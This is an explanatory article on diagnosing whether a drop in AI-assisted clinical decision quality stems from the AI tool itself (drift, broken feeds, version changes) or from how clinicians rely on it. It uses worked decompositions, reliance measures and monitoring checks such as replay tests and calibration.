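# Telling whether a decline in AI-assisted decisions comes from the tool or from its use

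## What can change when an AI adviser stops helping?

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system supplies a prediction, an alert or advice, and a person makes the decision. For example, radiologists read scans with software that marks suspicious spots, judges see a risk score before they set bail, and company planners adjust a model's sales forecasts. The quality of the decision therefore depends on both the system's output and what the person does with it.

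Decisions made with AI advice sometimes get worse over time, or the advice stops making a difference. A fault in the AI system can cause this, but the same figures can also appear because staff have begun to dismiss alerts or because the hospital has changed how it counts the disease. In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) on monitoring AI devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, named user behavior and workflow alongside changes in patients and data. Few developers plan for such monitoring. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found a surveillance plan for only 9% of the AI health tools registered with the FDA.

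### From the case to the outcome

Imagine a hospital with a sepsis alert. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment matters a great deal. The tool, meaning the AI system whose output a person sees before deciding, sits in the middle of a chain:

1. Case: a patient comes in with a fever and a possible infection.
2. Input: nurses and laboratory machines record temperature, pulse and blood results, and the hospital's record system passes them to the tool.
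3. Output: the tool calculates a risk and shows an alert if the risk is above a threshold.
4. Judgment: a doctor sees the alert, compares it with her own impression and makes up her mind.
5. Action: she orders antibiotics, and a nurse gives them.
6. Outcome: the patient recovers or gets worse, and a clerk enters a diagnosis code, which the hospital later uses to count the alert as right or wrong.

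In *From model failure to system harm*, Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026) trace much the same path for healthcare AI, from a weakness in the data to the output, the human response, a decision and possibly an injury. They warn against equating a technical failure with harm to a patient, since a doctor may catch the error, and against assuming that correct output is safe. A tool that correctly refers more patients than the specialists can see will make everyone wait longer.

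A trial in Kenya measured the quality of a language model's advice, how clinicians responded to it and how their patients fared. The patients' outcomes could not have been predicted from the quality of the advice. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomized 103 clinical officers, mid-level practitioners who deliver much of the country's primary care, to work with or without the model. Experts reviewed 1,000 of its most serious alerts and rated about 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers followed it fully in 19.5% of those encounters, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%, and the experts judged the officer's choice clinically justified in only 28.4%. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the model and 2.0% in the group without it, and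 the adjusted difference was not significant.

### Measuring the tool, the people and the two together

Suppose the hospital reviews 100 patients for whom the right answer, treat or wait, is now known. Standalone performance is how often the tool's own output is right, whatever people do with it, say for 80 of the 100 patients. Unassisted performance is how often the same doctors are right without the tool, say for 70. Assisted performance is how often they are right when they have it, say for 78. The benefit is assisted minus unassisted performance, here 8 more correct decisions per 100 patients.

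The tool and the doctors are both right about 62 patients and both wrong about 12, and where they agree the doctors keep their answer. They disagree about the other 26, with the tool right about 18 and the doctors right about 8. The doctors adopt the tool's answer for 12 of the 18 and for 4 of the 8, keeping their own correct answer for the other 4, so they end up right about 62 + 12 + 4 = 78 patients. Reliance is the share of disagreements in which the person adopts the tool's answer, which here is 16 of 26, or 62%. Doctors who could perfectly sort good advice from bad would be right about 88 patients, more than the tool's 80.

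The usual terms for bad sorting, misuse and disuse, come from Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 paper on autopilots, alarms and other automation. Misuse is overreliance, or following a tool when one should not, and disuse is neglect of a tool one should follow. The 26 disagreements above include four cases of misuse and six of disuse. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) also defines over-reliance and under-reliance case by case, as accepting incorrect advice and rejecting correct advice. Such counts depend on hindsight, and a doctor who gives antibiotics on a false alarm may have made the sensible choice given what she knew at the time.

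Parasuraman and Riley traced much of the disuse of automation to false alarms, and much of the false-alarm problem to designers who set the alarm threshold without considering how rare the condition is. So the first sign of a flaw in the tool can be that people get into the habit of not using it.

### Three kinds of drift

Drift is a fall in standalone performance because the inputs, the cases, or the link between inputs and outcomes have changed. Write X for what the tool reads about a patient and Y for what happens to that patient. Dolin and colleagues separate three changes in the data that can cause it:

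- Covariate shift: the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, while the risk at given inputs, P(Y|X), stays the same. The hospital starts to admit older patients, but a 75-year-old with given readings is in as much danger as before.
- Label shift: the outcome becomes more or less frequent, so P(Y) changes, while patients with a given outcome look as they always did. Flu in winter is the standard example.
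- Concept drift: P(Y|X) changes while P(X) does not. After a new treatment guideline, the same readings lead to different outcomes.

People use these words loosely, and the FDA's request does not distinguish between data drift, concept drift and model drift. The categories also overlap. A change in how common the outcome is will generally change the risk for given inputs too, because P(Y|X) = P(X|Y)P(Y)/P(X) by Bayes' rule. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) makes this point about the formal definitions.

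A tool's alerts can become less accurate because the event it predicts has become rarer. The Veterans Health Administration scores more than five million primary-care patients for their risk of hospital admission or death within 90 days. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examined patients in the top tenth of scores and found that 18.3% were admitted or died in 2016, compared with 14.3% in 2020. Over the same period, the rate in the whole population fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. In both years the top tenth contained about 48% of all the patients who had the event. If a tool flags a fixed tenth of the population and catches a constant share of a shrinking number of events, more of the patients it flags must be false alarms, and this accounts for nearly the whole fall. The study also found marked shifts in 19 input variables,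 but retraining the model without them did not lessen the drift. A nurse who phones flagged patients would notice that fewer of them were in trouble, so the tool got worse by that measure, but it still found about the same share of the patients who had the event.

The pandemic also provided a clear example of a changed link between a symptom and a disease. In April 2020 the University of Michigan Hospital switched off a widely used sepsis alert from the company Epic because of spurious alerts. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, attribute the spurious alerts to a change in the hospital's patients, which altered the link between fever and bacterial sepsis. The change in patients is covariate shift, and the change in what fever indicates is concept drift. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction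 Models* conjectures that such shifts occur together more often than not. This seems right, and it means that identifying the type of drift rarely reveals its source.

### The candidate causes

Drift covers only part of the chain. At the invented hospital, any of the following could be behind a disappointing year.

| What changed | Example | What moves first |
|---|---|---|
| Software or version | An update raises the alert threshold, so alerts come hours later | Standalone performance |
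| Data feed | Results for lactate, a blood value that rises in sepsis, stop reaching the tool, which fills in a normal value | Standalone performance |
| Case mix | The hospital opens a cancer ward, where white-cell counts mean something different | Standalone performance, often unassisted performance too |
| How often people follow | After a winter of false alarms, doctors dismiss alerts unread | Reliance |
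| Which outputs people follow | Doctors accept alerts about surgical patients, where the tool is weak, and reject alerts about the elderly, where it is strong | Assisted performance, even at the same reliance |
| Unassisted skill | New doctors wait for the alert and no longer look for early signs | Unassisted performance |
| Workflow or staffing | With one nurse fewer at night, antibiotics arrive two hours after the order | Outcomes, after the same decisions |
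| Outcome recording | A new definition of sepsis leaves out mild cases, so alerts that once counted as right count as false | The measurement alone |

A version change can leave the trained model unchanged. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* lists preprocessing code, thresholds, data interfaces and software dependencies among the things that can change what the user sees. If a hospital asks its vendor whether "the model" has changed, the vendor may truthfully say no even though one of these other components has.

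Broken data feeds are awkward to classify. Dolin and colleagues count missing test results after a switch of record system as covariate shift, which is statistically fair because the inputs have changed. *An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers* lists lost data connections separately from drift. The separate listing is more useful for diagnosing a decline, because a test for changed inputs will flag both a dead laboratory connection and a new patient population, but only the connection needs repair.

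The way outcomes are recorded can change quickly. The *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*, by Finlayson and colleagues, reports that after the US government introduced new sepsis codes and payment categories, recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost overnight, while the reported death rate among patients with sepsis fell. This was probably because hospitals had begun to record milder cases. The accuracy of a sepsis tool scored against those codes would have appeared to change just as suddenly. When an automated judge grades a clinical AI system, the judge can also change. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that the judge's developer may update the underlying model or someone may revise the scoring rules. A correct alert can also look false because the doctor acted on it and the patient stayed well.

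There is less evidence of lost skill than the concern about it suggests. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports that people readily accepted an AI system's help in judging news but did not learn to detect false stories themselves. Skill can also grow. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) describes a study by Riedl and Bogert in which chess players improved or stagnated depending on how they engaged with AI feedback. Most experiments on AI-assisted decisions last a single session, which is too short to detect either a loss or a gain in skill.

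### When the benefit shrinks and nothing has got worse

The tool's benefit is the number of patients doctors get right with it minus the number they get right without it, so the benefit can fall because doctors improve on their own. Return to the 100 patients and suppose that after a year the doctors have become better at spotting sepsis. They now get 76 right without the tool, because they are right about six patients whom only the tool used to get right. Disagreements between the doctors and the tool drop from 26 to 20. The doctors treat advice exactly as before, adopting it in two thirds of the disagreements where the tool is right (8 of 12) and in half of those where it is wrong (4 of 8). With the tool they now get 68 + 8 + 4 = 80 right. That is two more than a year earlier, but the tool's benefit has halved from 8 patients to 4.

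| | Tool alone | Doctors alone | Doctors with tool | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80 | 70 | 78 | 8 |
| Doctors have learned | 80 | 76 | 80 | 4 |
| Doctors have lost skill | 80 | 61 | 75 | 14 |
| Doctors follow the wrong outputs | 80 | 70 | 70 | 0 |

In the row for lost skill, the doctors are now wrong about nine patients whom both they and the tool used to get right. Care has become worse, yet the benefit has nearly doubled, so a hospital that tracked only benefit would conclude that care had improved. In the bottom row, the doctors still adopt the tool's answer in 16 of 26 disagreements, but they now adopt all eight of its wrong answers and only eight of its 18 right ones, so the benefit is gone even though reliance is unchanged. Dividing a real loss among such causes takes more algebra, but even these rows show that a hospital can't identify the cause from a single figure.

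Experiments are consistent with the idea that the benefit of AI help depends on how much better the tool performs than the person. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI and found that people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations on average. Where the experiments had also tested the AI alone, the gain was larger when the AI alone outperformed people alone. They treat that pattern as exploratory because the experiments also differed in many other ways.

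### A decline, or a tool that never helped

Showing that an AI adviser's benefit has declined requires two measurements, an early one and a late one. Often only the late one exists, and people compare it with a figure from the vendor's brochure or from another hospital. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* distinguishes temporal drift, which happens over time, from setting drift, which is a mismatch between where developers trained a model and where people use it. Finlayson and colleagues give examples of such a mismatch. A Chinese system for diagnosing cataracts was more than 98% accurate in its pilot and less than 89% accurate in a trial across several hospitals. A model of rheumatoid arthritis outcomes had an AUC (the probability that it ranks a random case with the outcome above a random case without it) of 0.91 at a university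 hospital and 0.74 at a public safety-net hospital. Staff at the public hospital could easily conclude that the model had deteriorated, although it had never worked better there.

Comparing assisted performance with that of the tool alone can also falsely suggest a decline. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people with AI performed 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two, person or AI, working alone. The doctors in the example have this common shortfall from the first day, with 78 right answers against the tool's 80. It may be a good reason to change how they use the tool, but it doesn't show that something has broken.

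Showing that a tool never helped is hard too. In the Kenyan trial, the estimate ranged from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so a modest benefit remains possible. The officers with the tool also wrote more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. If the same clinics again found no difference in treatment failures next year, that would not be evidence of a decline.

Identifying the cause matters because the remedies have little in common. Finlayson and colleagues match each cause of trouble to a response, including retraining the model, remapping variables, educating clinicians and switching the tool off. Their supplement describes a model for predicting deaths in intensive care that suddenly lost accuracy when the hospital changed its data software from CareVue to MetaVision, which recorded the same measurements slightly differently. Changing the data input solved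 the problem, which staff training could not have done. Retraining a model likewise doesn't help if nobody opens its alerts.

The wrong remedy can also make decisions worse. Suppose the lactate feed at the invented hospital fails and the tool drops from 80 right answers to 60. Managers see poor results, blame the doctors for being stubborn and persuade them to follow the tool every time. The doctors, who would have got 70 right on their own, now get 60.

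## How can a fall in assisted performance be divided between tool and use?

Managers need to know how much of a fall in performance comes from the tool and how much from the way doctors use it, so that they don't blame doctors for a broken data feed. A hospital can make a first estimate with simple arithmetic if it knows what the doctors would have decided without the tool.

### Four kinds of case

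Take a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to treat for sepsis, and sort the cases by who gets them right when working alone:

- a is the share of cases that both the tool and the person get right
- b is the share that only the tool gets right
- c is the share that only the person gets right
- d is the share that neither gets right

The tool's standalone accuracy is a + b, and the person's unassisted accuracy is a + c. The two disagree only in the b and c cases. Let r1 be the rate at which people follow the tool when it alone is right, and r0 the rate at which they follow it when it alone is wrong. If people keep every answer on which they and the tool agree, then:

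assisted accuracy = a + b × r1 + c × (1 − r0)

Subtracting a + c gives the tool's benefit, b × r1 − c × r0, which is the right answers people gain from the tool minus the right answers they lose by following it. Researchers already report both rates under other names. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), for instance, calls r1 "relative positive AI reliance" and 1 − r0 "relative positive self-reliance". Both rates exclude cases where the person and the tool agree because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, nobody can infer reliance from an answer the person already held.

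People sometimes drop an answer that the tool has just confirmed. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) gives counts from seven clinical studies in which doctors made a diagnosis, saw the output of a real or simulated AI system, and then made a final diagnosis. The formula comes within one percentage point of the true assisted accuracy in six of the seven studies. The exception is a small study of spinal X-rays, where the formula gives 90.3% and the true figure was 88.2%. The orthopedists in that study abandoned 16 of the 177 correct answers they shared with the tool and corrected 10 of the 14 shared mistakes. The assumption is therefore usually accurate enough to explain a fall of eight points, but not a fall of one point.

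The two rates can also change how one reads a result. In four of the seven studies, doctors with the AI did better than doctors alone but worse than the AI alone. Most of the loss in these four studies came from disuse. When only the AI was right, the doctors followed it between 16% and 41% of the time, whereas they kept their answer about 85% to 91% of the time when only they were right. That second rate doesn't fit the explanation given by Campagner and colleagues, who call the pattern a "dominance trap", in which a strong tool erodes people's willingness to correct it.

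### A worked example

Suppose the hospital compares two years of sepsis decisions.

| | a | b | c | d | r1 | r0 | Assisted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.880 |
| After | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.802 |

The tool's accuracy has dropped from 0.85 to 0.78. The doctors' unassisted accuracy is 0.80 in both years, so their skill has not changed, but they now follow the tool less often when it is right and more often when it is wrong. The benefit of using the tool has fallen from 0.08 to 0.002.

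The fall of 0.078 can be divided by changing the tool and the follow rates one at a time. With the new tool and the old follow rates, accuracy would be 0.66 + 0.12 × 0.8 + 0.14 × 0.6 = 0.84. With the old tool and the new follow rates, it would also be 0.70 + 0.15 × 0.6 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.84. Each change alone lowers accuracy by 0.04. These two drops add up to 0.08, which is 0.002 more than the actual fall.

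The leftover 0.002 arises because the effect of each change depends on the other. Ignoring good advice lowers performance less when the tool gives less of it, which reduces the fall by 0.03 × 0.2 = 0.006. Accepting bad advice lowers performance more when the tool gives more of it, which increases the fall by 0.04 × 0.1 = 0.004. The difference is 0.002.

The order of the calculation determines whether the leftover is assigned to the tool or to use. If the tool changes first, its share is 0.88 − 0.84 = 0.04 and the share of use is 0.84 − 0.802 = 0.038. If the follow rates change first, the tool's share is 0.038 and the share of use is 0.04. Neither order is more correct, so the usual solution is to average the two results, which assigns 0.039 to each.

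### Where the averaging comes from

Demographers faced this problem long before AI advisers existed. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) traces the averaged version to a 1955 paper by the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa, who wanted to know how much of the difference between two populations' death rates came from their age structure and how much from different death rates at the same age. In the hospital, the four kinds of case correspond to the age groups, and accuracy within each kind corresponds to the death rate at each age.

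Kitagawa multiplied each change by the average of the other quantity over the two populations. For the tool, this gives a loss of 0.04 from a, a loss of 0.03 × 0.7 = 0.021 from b and a gain of 0.04 × 0.55 = 0.022 from c, for a net loss of 0.039. For use, it gives a loss of 0.135 × 0.2 = 0.027 from ignoring more good advice and 0.12 × 0.1 = 0.012 from accepting more bad advice, which also adds up to 0.039. The breakdown is more useful than the total because it shows that ignoring more good advice caused over twice the loss of accepting more bad advice. The calculation needs only the shares and rates, so a hospital can do it without passing on patient records.

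In 1973 the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder independently developed a regression version of Kitagawa's method to study wage gaps. Kitagawa's method is the special case in which outcomes are yes-or-no and categories are separate, as they are here. The original Oaxaca-Blinder method uses one order and assigns the whole leftover to one of the two factors. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) warns that the two orders can give quite different answers when the leftover is large.

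The average is also the Shapley value, a game theory rule that divides a joint result among players by averaging what each adds over every order in which they could join. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) works through the algebra for refused loans and arrives at Kitagawa's pattern, in which each factor's change is multiplied by the other factor's average. It also extends the method to more than two factors.

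*Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (2026) argues, however, that if the two orders give a factor opposite signs, averaging them destroys information about its size. This could easily happen with an AI adviser. Suppose an update moves the original shares to a = 0.65, b = 0.19, c = 0.15 and d = 0.01. The tool now solves more hard cases but makes new mistakes on easy ones. Meanwhile the doctors have become complacent and follow it 80% of the time whether it is right or wrong. At the old follow rates the update would have raised accuracy by 0.012, but at the new ones it lowers accuracy by 0.008. The update helps doctors who check the tool and harms doctors who don't, but the average is a gain of 0.002, which makes it look as if the update hardly mattered. A hospital should therefore report both orders next to the average.

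### What else ends up in the tool's share

The four shares depend on both the tool and the person, so they also change when the person does. When the doctors in the earlier example lost skill, nine patients in 100 moved from "both right" to "only the tool right". The follow rates did not change, so a two-way split would attribute the whole three-point fall to the tool, even though its accuracy had not changed. The worked example avoids this problem only because a + c is 0.80 in both years. Harder patients would also shift the shares, even with the same tool and doctors.

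To separate the effect of the tool from that of the doctors' skill, the hospital needs a common set of cases answered by the old tool, by the new tool, and by the doctors working unassisted, both early and late. It can then calculate the four shares for every combination and average the results over the six orders in which tool, skill and use could change.

A tool can also become less useful without becoming less accurate. Suppose that retraining leaves its accuracy at 0.85 but its mistakes now coincide more with the doctors' mistakes, so that a = 0.75, b = 0.10, c = 0.05 and d = 0.10. At the old follow rates, assisted accuracy falls from 0.88 to 0.86. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives how people's errors and a model's errors must be related for the pair to outperform either alone. Current models did not meet those conditions on a range of real forecasting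 benchmarks, and prompting them to make different mistakes from people had little effect. The tool's share of a fall is therefore not the same as drift, and a hospital that monitors only standalone accuracy would miss this kind of loss.

### Comparing people with the best they could do

The four-cell split compares people with their own past. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, compare them with an ideal decision-maker instead. They start from four scores, which can be accuracy or any other payoff:

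- Rational baseline: the score from always following the tool or always following the person, whichever is better on average.
- Rational benchmark: the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, and each time picks the answer with the better expected payoff.
- Mis-reliant benchmark: the best score an ideal decision-maker could get while adopting the tool's answer in the same share of disagreements as the real people did.
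- Behavioral performance: the score the real people got.

The reliance loss is the gap between the rational benchmark and the mis-reliant benchmark, and it comes from following the tool too often or too rarely. The discrimination loss is the gap between the mis-reliant benchmark and behavioral performance, and it comes from following the tool in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the distance from the baseline to the rational benchmark, which is the most anyone could gain by combining the two sources of advice.

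They then reanalysed three published experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, online participants answered multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. Some participants also saw explanations of the advice. People with AI advice outperformed both people alone and the AI alone, but explanations brought no further improvement, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that they made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI more often than was ideal. But this lowered their performance very little, since the mis-reliant benchmark was close to the rational benchmark in every condition. Nearly all the loss was discrimination loss. Participants could therefore have gained a lot from knowing which questions the AI tended to get wrong, but almost nothing from being told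 to trust it less.

The same calculation works for two periods. Before the decline in the worked example, the doctors disagreed with the tool in 0.25 of all cases, including 0.16 in which they then adopted its answer. An ideal decision-maker who had to adopt the tool's answer equally often would do so in all 0.15 where the tool was right and in only 0.01 where it was wrong, and would score 0.94.

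| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational benchmark | 0.950 | 0.920 | −0.030 |
| Mis-reliant benchmark | 0.940 | 0.898 | −0.042 |
| Behavioral performance | 0.880 | 0.802 | −0.078 |
| Reliance loss, in accuracy | 0.010 | 0.022 | +0.012 |
| Discrimination loss, in accuracy | 0.060 | 0.096 | +0.036 |

Of the 0.078 fall, 0.030 comes from a lower ceiling, 0.012 from following the tool at a worse rate and 0.036 from following it in worse-chosen cases. The doctors followed the tool in 55% of disagreements, down from 64%, yet they over-rely on it more than before because the ideal rate fell further, from 60% to 46%.

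This division attributes 0.048 of the fall to people, compared with 0.039 under the four-cell split. The ceiling falls by only 0.030 because an ideal decision-maker would catch most of the tool's new mistakes, and the framework counts any failure to catch them as a loss from use. Even if the doctors had kept the same follow rates, their distance from the ceiling would have grown from 0.07 to 0.08. The four-cell split seems better for deciding what to repair, because it measures how much the tool's decline lowered the performance of the doctors the hospital actually has. The framework of Guo and colleagues is better for deciding what kind of training those doctors need.

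The ideal decision-maker in the table always knows which of two conflicting answers is right, which no doctor could know from a patient's chart. Guo and colleagues therefore also calculate a lower bound by grouping similar cases and choosing the best answer for each group. A hospital should use the same grouping and the same payoffs in both years, and resample the cases to see how uncertain the losses are. It should also compare the losses in plain accuracy, because the divisor can change between years. In the example it changes from 0.10 to 0.12, partly because the baseline switches from the tool to the doctors. The divisor can also be very small. In another of the reanalysed experiments, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that the benchmark was barely above the baseline, and dividing by that gap makes minor losses look large.

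### Measuring the information a tool adds

Counting right and wrong answers works badly for probabilities and prices, where people often settle on a number between their own estimate and the tool's. More recent work measures information instead. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines a tool's complementary value as the extra payoff an ideal decision-maker could get from seeing the tool's output as well as the person's own decision.

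In a test of the measure, 421 people guessed house prices, first alone and then with a prediction from one of two AI models. The models were about equally accurate, but one also used two house features that the researchers had disguised so that participants couldn't interpret them. That model had the higher complementary value and reduced people's errors by 6.24 percentage points, compared with 5.96 for the other. This small difference grew when participants also saw which features carried information they lacked, with reductions of 6.94 and 5.31 points. The researchers built the complementarity into the task, so the experiment demonstrates the method more than it predicts what would happen in a hospital.

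Their reanalysis of a deepfake study with 5,524 participants shows how much of a tool's information people can fail to use. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the available information value, people's own judgments about 15%, and their AI-assisted judgments only about 30%. Tracking such figures over time would help to locate the source of a decline. If the tool's complementary value falls, it has less to add to what people already know. If that value holds steady but assisted decisions capture less of it, people are making worse use of the tool.

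*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) proves an exact version of this division for squared error and similar measures. The benefit of assistance equals the value that the tool's information adds to what the person already knows, minus the loss from using that information imperfectly. The paper's main example of imperfect use is double counting, in which people treat the tool's advice as independent evidence although it draws on the same facts as their own view.

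Suppose a doctor is estimating a quantity that has a variance of 1 before anyone looks at the patient, and that her reading and the tool's reading each have an error variance of 1. Working alone, she has an expected squared error of 0.50. If the tool uses entirely separate evidence, combining the two readings cuts the error to 0.33. If the tool uses only evidence the doctor has already seen, an ideal doctor would ignore it and stay at 0.50, but one who counts the evidence twice has an error of 0.56. The tool is equally accurate in both situations, and the doctor combines the readings in the same way. But when the evidence overlaps, the tool adds no information, and misusing it raises the doctor's error by 0.06. A vendor could cause this change from separate to overlapping evidence by adding lab results that doctors already read to the model.

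### When nobody recorded the unassisted answers

All these methods require the person's own answer to each case. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, note that many real workflows never produce one, because the recommendation is on the screen from the start. Asking people to answer first would solve this, but they may then be reluctant to change that answer.

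A coarser split needs only the tool's outputs, the final decisions and the true outcomes. In the worked example, the tool was right in 85% of cases before the decline. The doctors' final answer was right in 96% of the cases where the tool was right and 40% of those where it was wrong. After the decline, the tool was right in 78% of cases, and the doctors' figures were 94% when it was right and 32% when it was wrong. Kitagawa's averaging attributes 4.1 percentage points of the fall to the tool and 3.7 to the doctors, which is close to the result of the full split.

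It won't always be so close, and the doctors' share is harder to interpret. If they override fewer of the tool's mistakes, they may be deferring more or they may no longer recognize the mistakes. The tool can even be responsible for the doctors' share. In the example of the retrained tool whose mistakes came to coincide with the doctors', the coarse split would attribute the whole fall to the doctors because the tool's accuracy didn't change.

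### Accounting is not causation

Even with perfect records, all of these splits show only where the loss appears, which may not be where it began. *Decomposing mental health inequities* contrasts the Oaxaca-Blinder method with mediation analysis, which, unlike Oaxaca-Blinder, assumes that one factor lies on the causal path from another to the outcome. There is good reason to suspect such a path with an AI adviser, because people respond to the quality of its advice. Schoeffer and colleagues cite research in which people quickly came to over-rely on accurate automation and under-rely on unreliable automation.

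The loss of trust can also spread from one kind of case to another. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) models a person who keeps her own answer whenever she feels confident. When she is unsure, she follows the tool with a probability equal to how often it agrees with her in the confident cases. Suppose that in the unsure cases the tool is right 80% of the time and she is right 50% of the time. An update then makes the tool disagree with her in 30% of the confident cases, up from 10%. She now follows it in 70% of the unsure cases instead of 90%, and her accuracy there drops from 77% to 71%. The tool performs exactly as before in those cases, so the four-cell formula would attribute the whole loss to use, although an update to the tool caused it. This would happen even if the tool was right and she was wrong in the new disagreements. The researchers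 assumed this exact rule based on earlier experiments, and real people probably lose trust less mechanically.

In the worked example, restoring the tool raises accuracy from 0.802 to 0.84 if the doctors keep their new follow rates, and to 0.88 if they also go back to using the tool as they did before. The tool's decline may therefore have caused about half of the fall or all of it, and the same records fit both possibilities. Changes in use can also make the tool worse. If nurses who are tired of false alarms take fewer temperature readings, the tool's inputs deteriorate, and the split will count this as a tool problem even though it began with the users.

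*Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities* (2017) shows that the effects of hypothetical interventions can be written in the Oaxaca-Blinder form. The algebra hardly changes, but it needs the follow rates people would adopt if someone repaired the tool, and these can't be calculated from the hospital's two years of figures.

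## How can one check whether the tool itself has got worse?

To work out how much of a decline comes from the tool and how much from its use, a hospital needs to know how accurate the tool is now. It can start with checks that don't require data on patient outcomes. These need few resources, and they rule out explanations that would make the results of later checks harder to interpret.

### Version and configuration history

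The first thing to consult is a dated list of every change in the steps from patient to alert, including changes to the model's version, its threshold and the machines that supply its inputs. Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026), an expert group hosted by Britain's medicines regulator, describe in *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* a retrospective evaluation of a breast-screening AI whose recall rate, the share of women it would call back for more tests, tripled. The AI had not changed, but a software update to the mammography equipment had subtly altered the images.

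The list should also record which patients get a score. Vanderbilt University Medical Center runs a model that predicts suicidal thoughts or attempts within 30 days. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, report that in the model's first year staff had to screen about 19 flagged patients to find one who had such thoughts or made an attempt. In February 2021 the figure jumped to 136. The hospital had started using the model on a much broader group of patients, and the figure for the original group was still about 22.

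A change log contains only what somebody thought worth recording, and it can't show whether the patients themselves have changed. Davis and colleagues note that users may notice a failing tool before any monitor does, so dated complaints belong in the log too.

### Replaying old cases

A replay test runs the tool again on a fixed set of past cases with known answers. The hospital stores each case's inputs exactly as the tool received them, along with the tool's output. An ordinary risk model always gives the same output for the same input, so if even one patient's score differs on replay, something in the software has changed. Comparing the new scores with the known answers shows whether the change made the tool better or worse.

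A test that feeds stored cases straight into the model skips the code that converts units and fills in missing values. Starting from the raw records tests that code too, but not the live connection to the laboratory.

A replay test can't detect a change in the patients. Suppose the tool is right for 85% of patients without cancer and 60% of patients with it, and the stored cases date from before the hospital opened its cancer ward. If 28% of today's patients are on that ward, the tool's live accuracy is 78%, but the replay still gives 85%. Running the old and new versions silently on today's patients would at least compare them on the patients the tool now serves.

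Repeated use can also make the stored cases a less reliable test. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* warns that a sealed test set stops being independent once its results start to guide revisions. If a vendor adjusts each update until it passes the hospital's replay test, a pass no longer shows whether the tool has got worse. If a second AI system grades the replayed answers, the hospital has to freeze that system's settings as well. The same paper cites an audit of three commercial AI scribes, which write up doctors' notes. Changing only the grading system's instruction raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

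### Missing and late inputs

If a laboratory connection fails, the share of missing inputs rises at once, but outcomes can take weeks to arrive. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in one large healthcare organization for 18 to 24 months. Outcomes took one to three days to arrive for a system that predicted transfer to intensive care, and two to eight weeks for one that supported diagnosis in outpatient clinics. Of the other two systems, one predicted sepsis and the other predicted bad outcomes after CT or MR scans. Nobody changed the models, their input definitions or their thresholds during the study.

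Even so, inputs were missing more often. In the two acute-care systems, the inputs with the largest increases in missingness were recent vital signs, laboratory results still pending when the system ran, and fields staff had to fill in. A replay test would have found nothing wrong with any of these systems, because the stored cases would have included the missing inputs.

Counting missing or late inputs doesn't detect inputs that arrive on time but no longer mean the same thing, like the mammograms after the software update. Tests for changes in input values can detect those, but they also flag harmless changes.

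### Calibration and AUC on fresh cases

The hospital needs recent cases with known outcomes to measure the tool's current accuracy. AUC measures only how well the tool ranks patients, not its calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. If a fault halved every predicted risk, the ranking and the AUC would stay the same, but a patient with a true risk of 30% would be scored at 15%, below a 20% alert threshold.

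A standard way to measure calibration is a logistic regression of the outcome on the log-odds of the predicted risk. Ideally the slope is 1 and the intercept 0. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. Kopanitsa compared both measures across three periods: before deployment, the first six months of use, and the time after that.

| System | AUC: before, early, later | Calibration slope: before, early, later |
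|---|---|---|
| A: intensive-care transfer | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| B: sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| C: outpatient diagnosis | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
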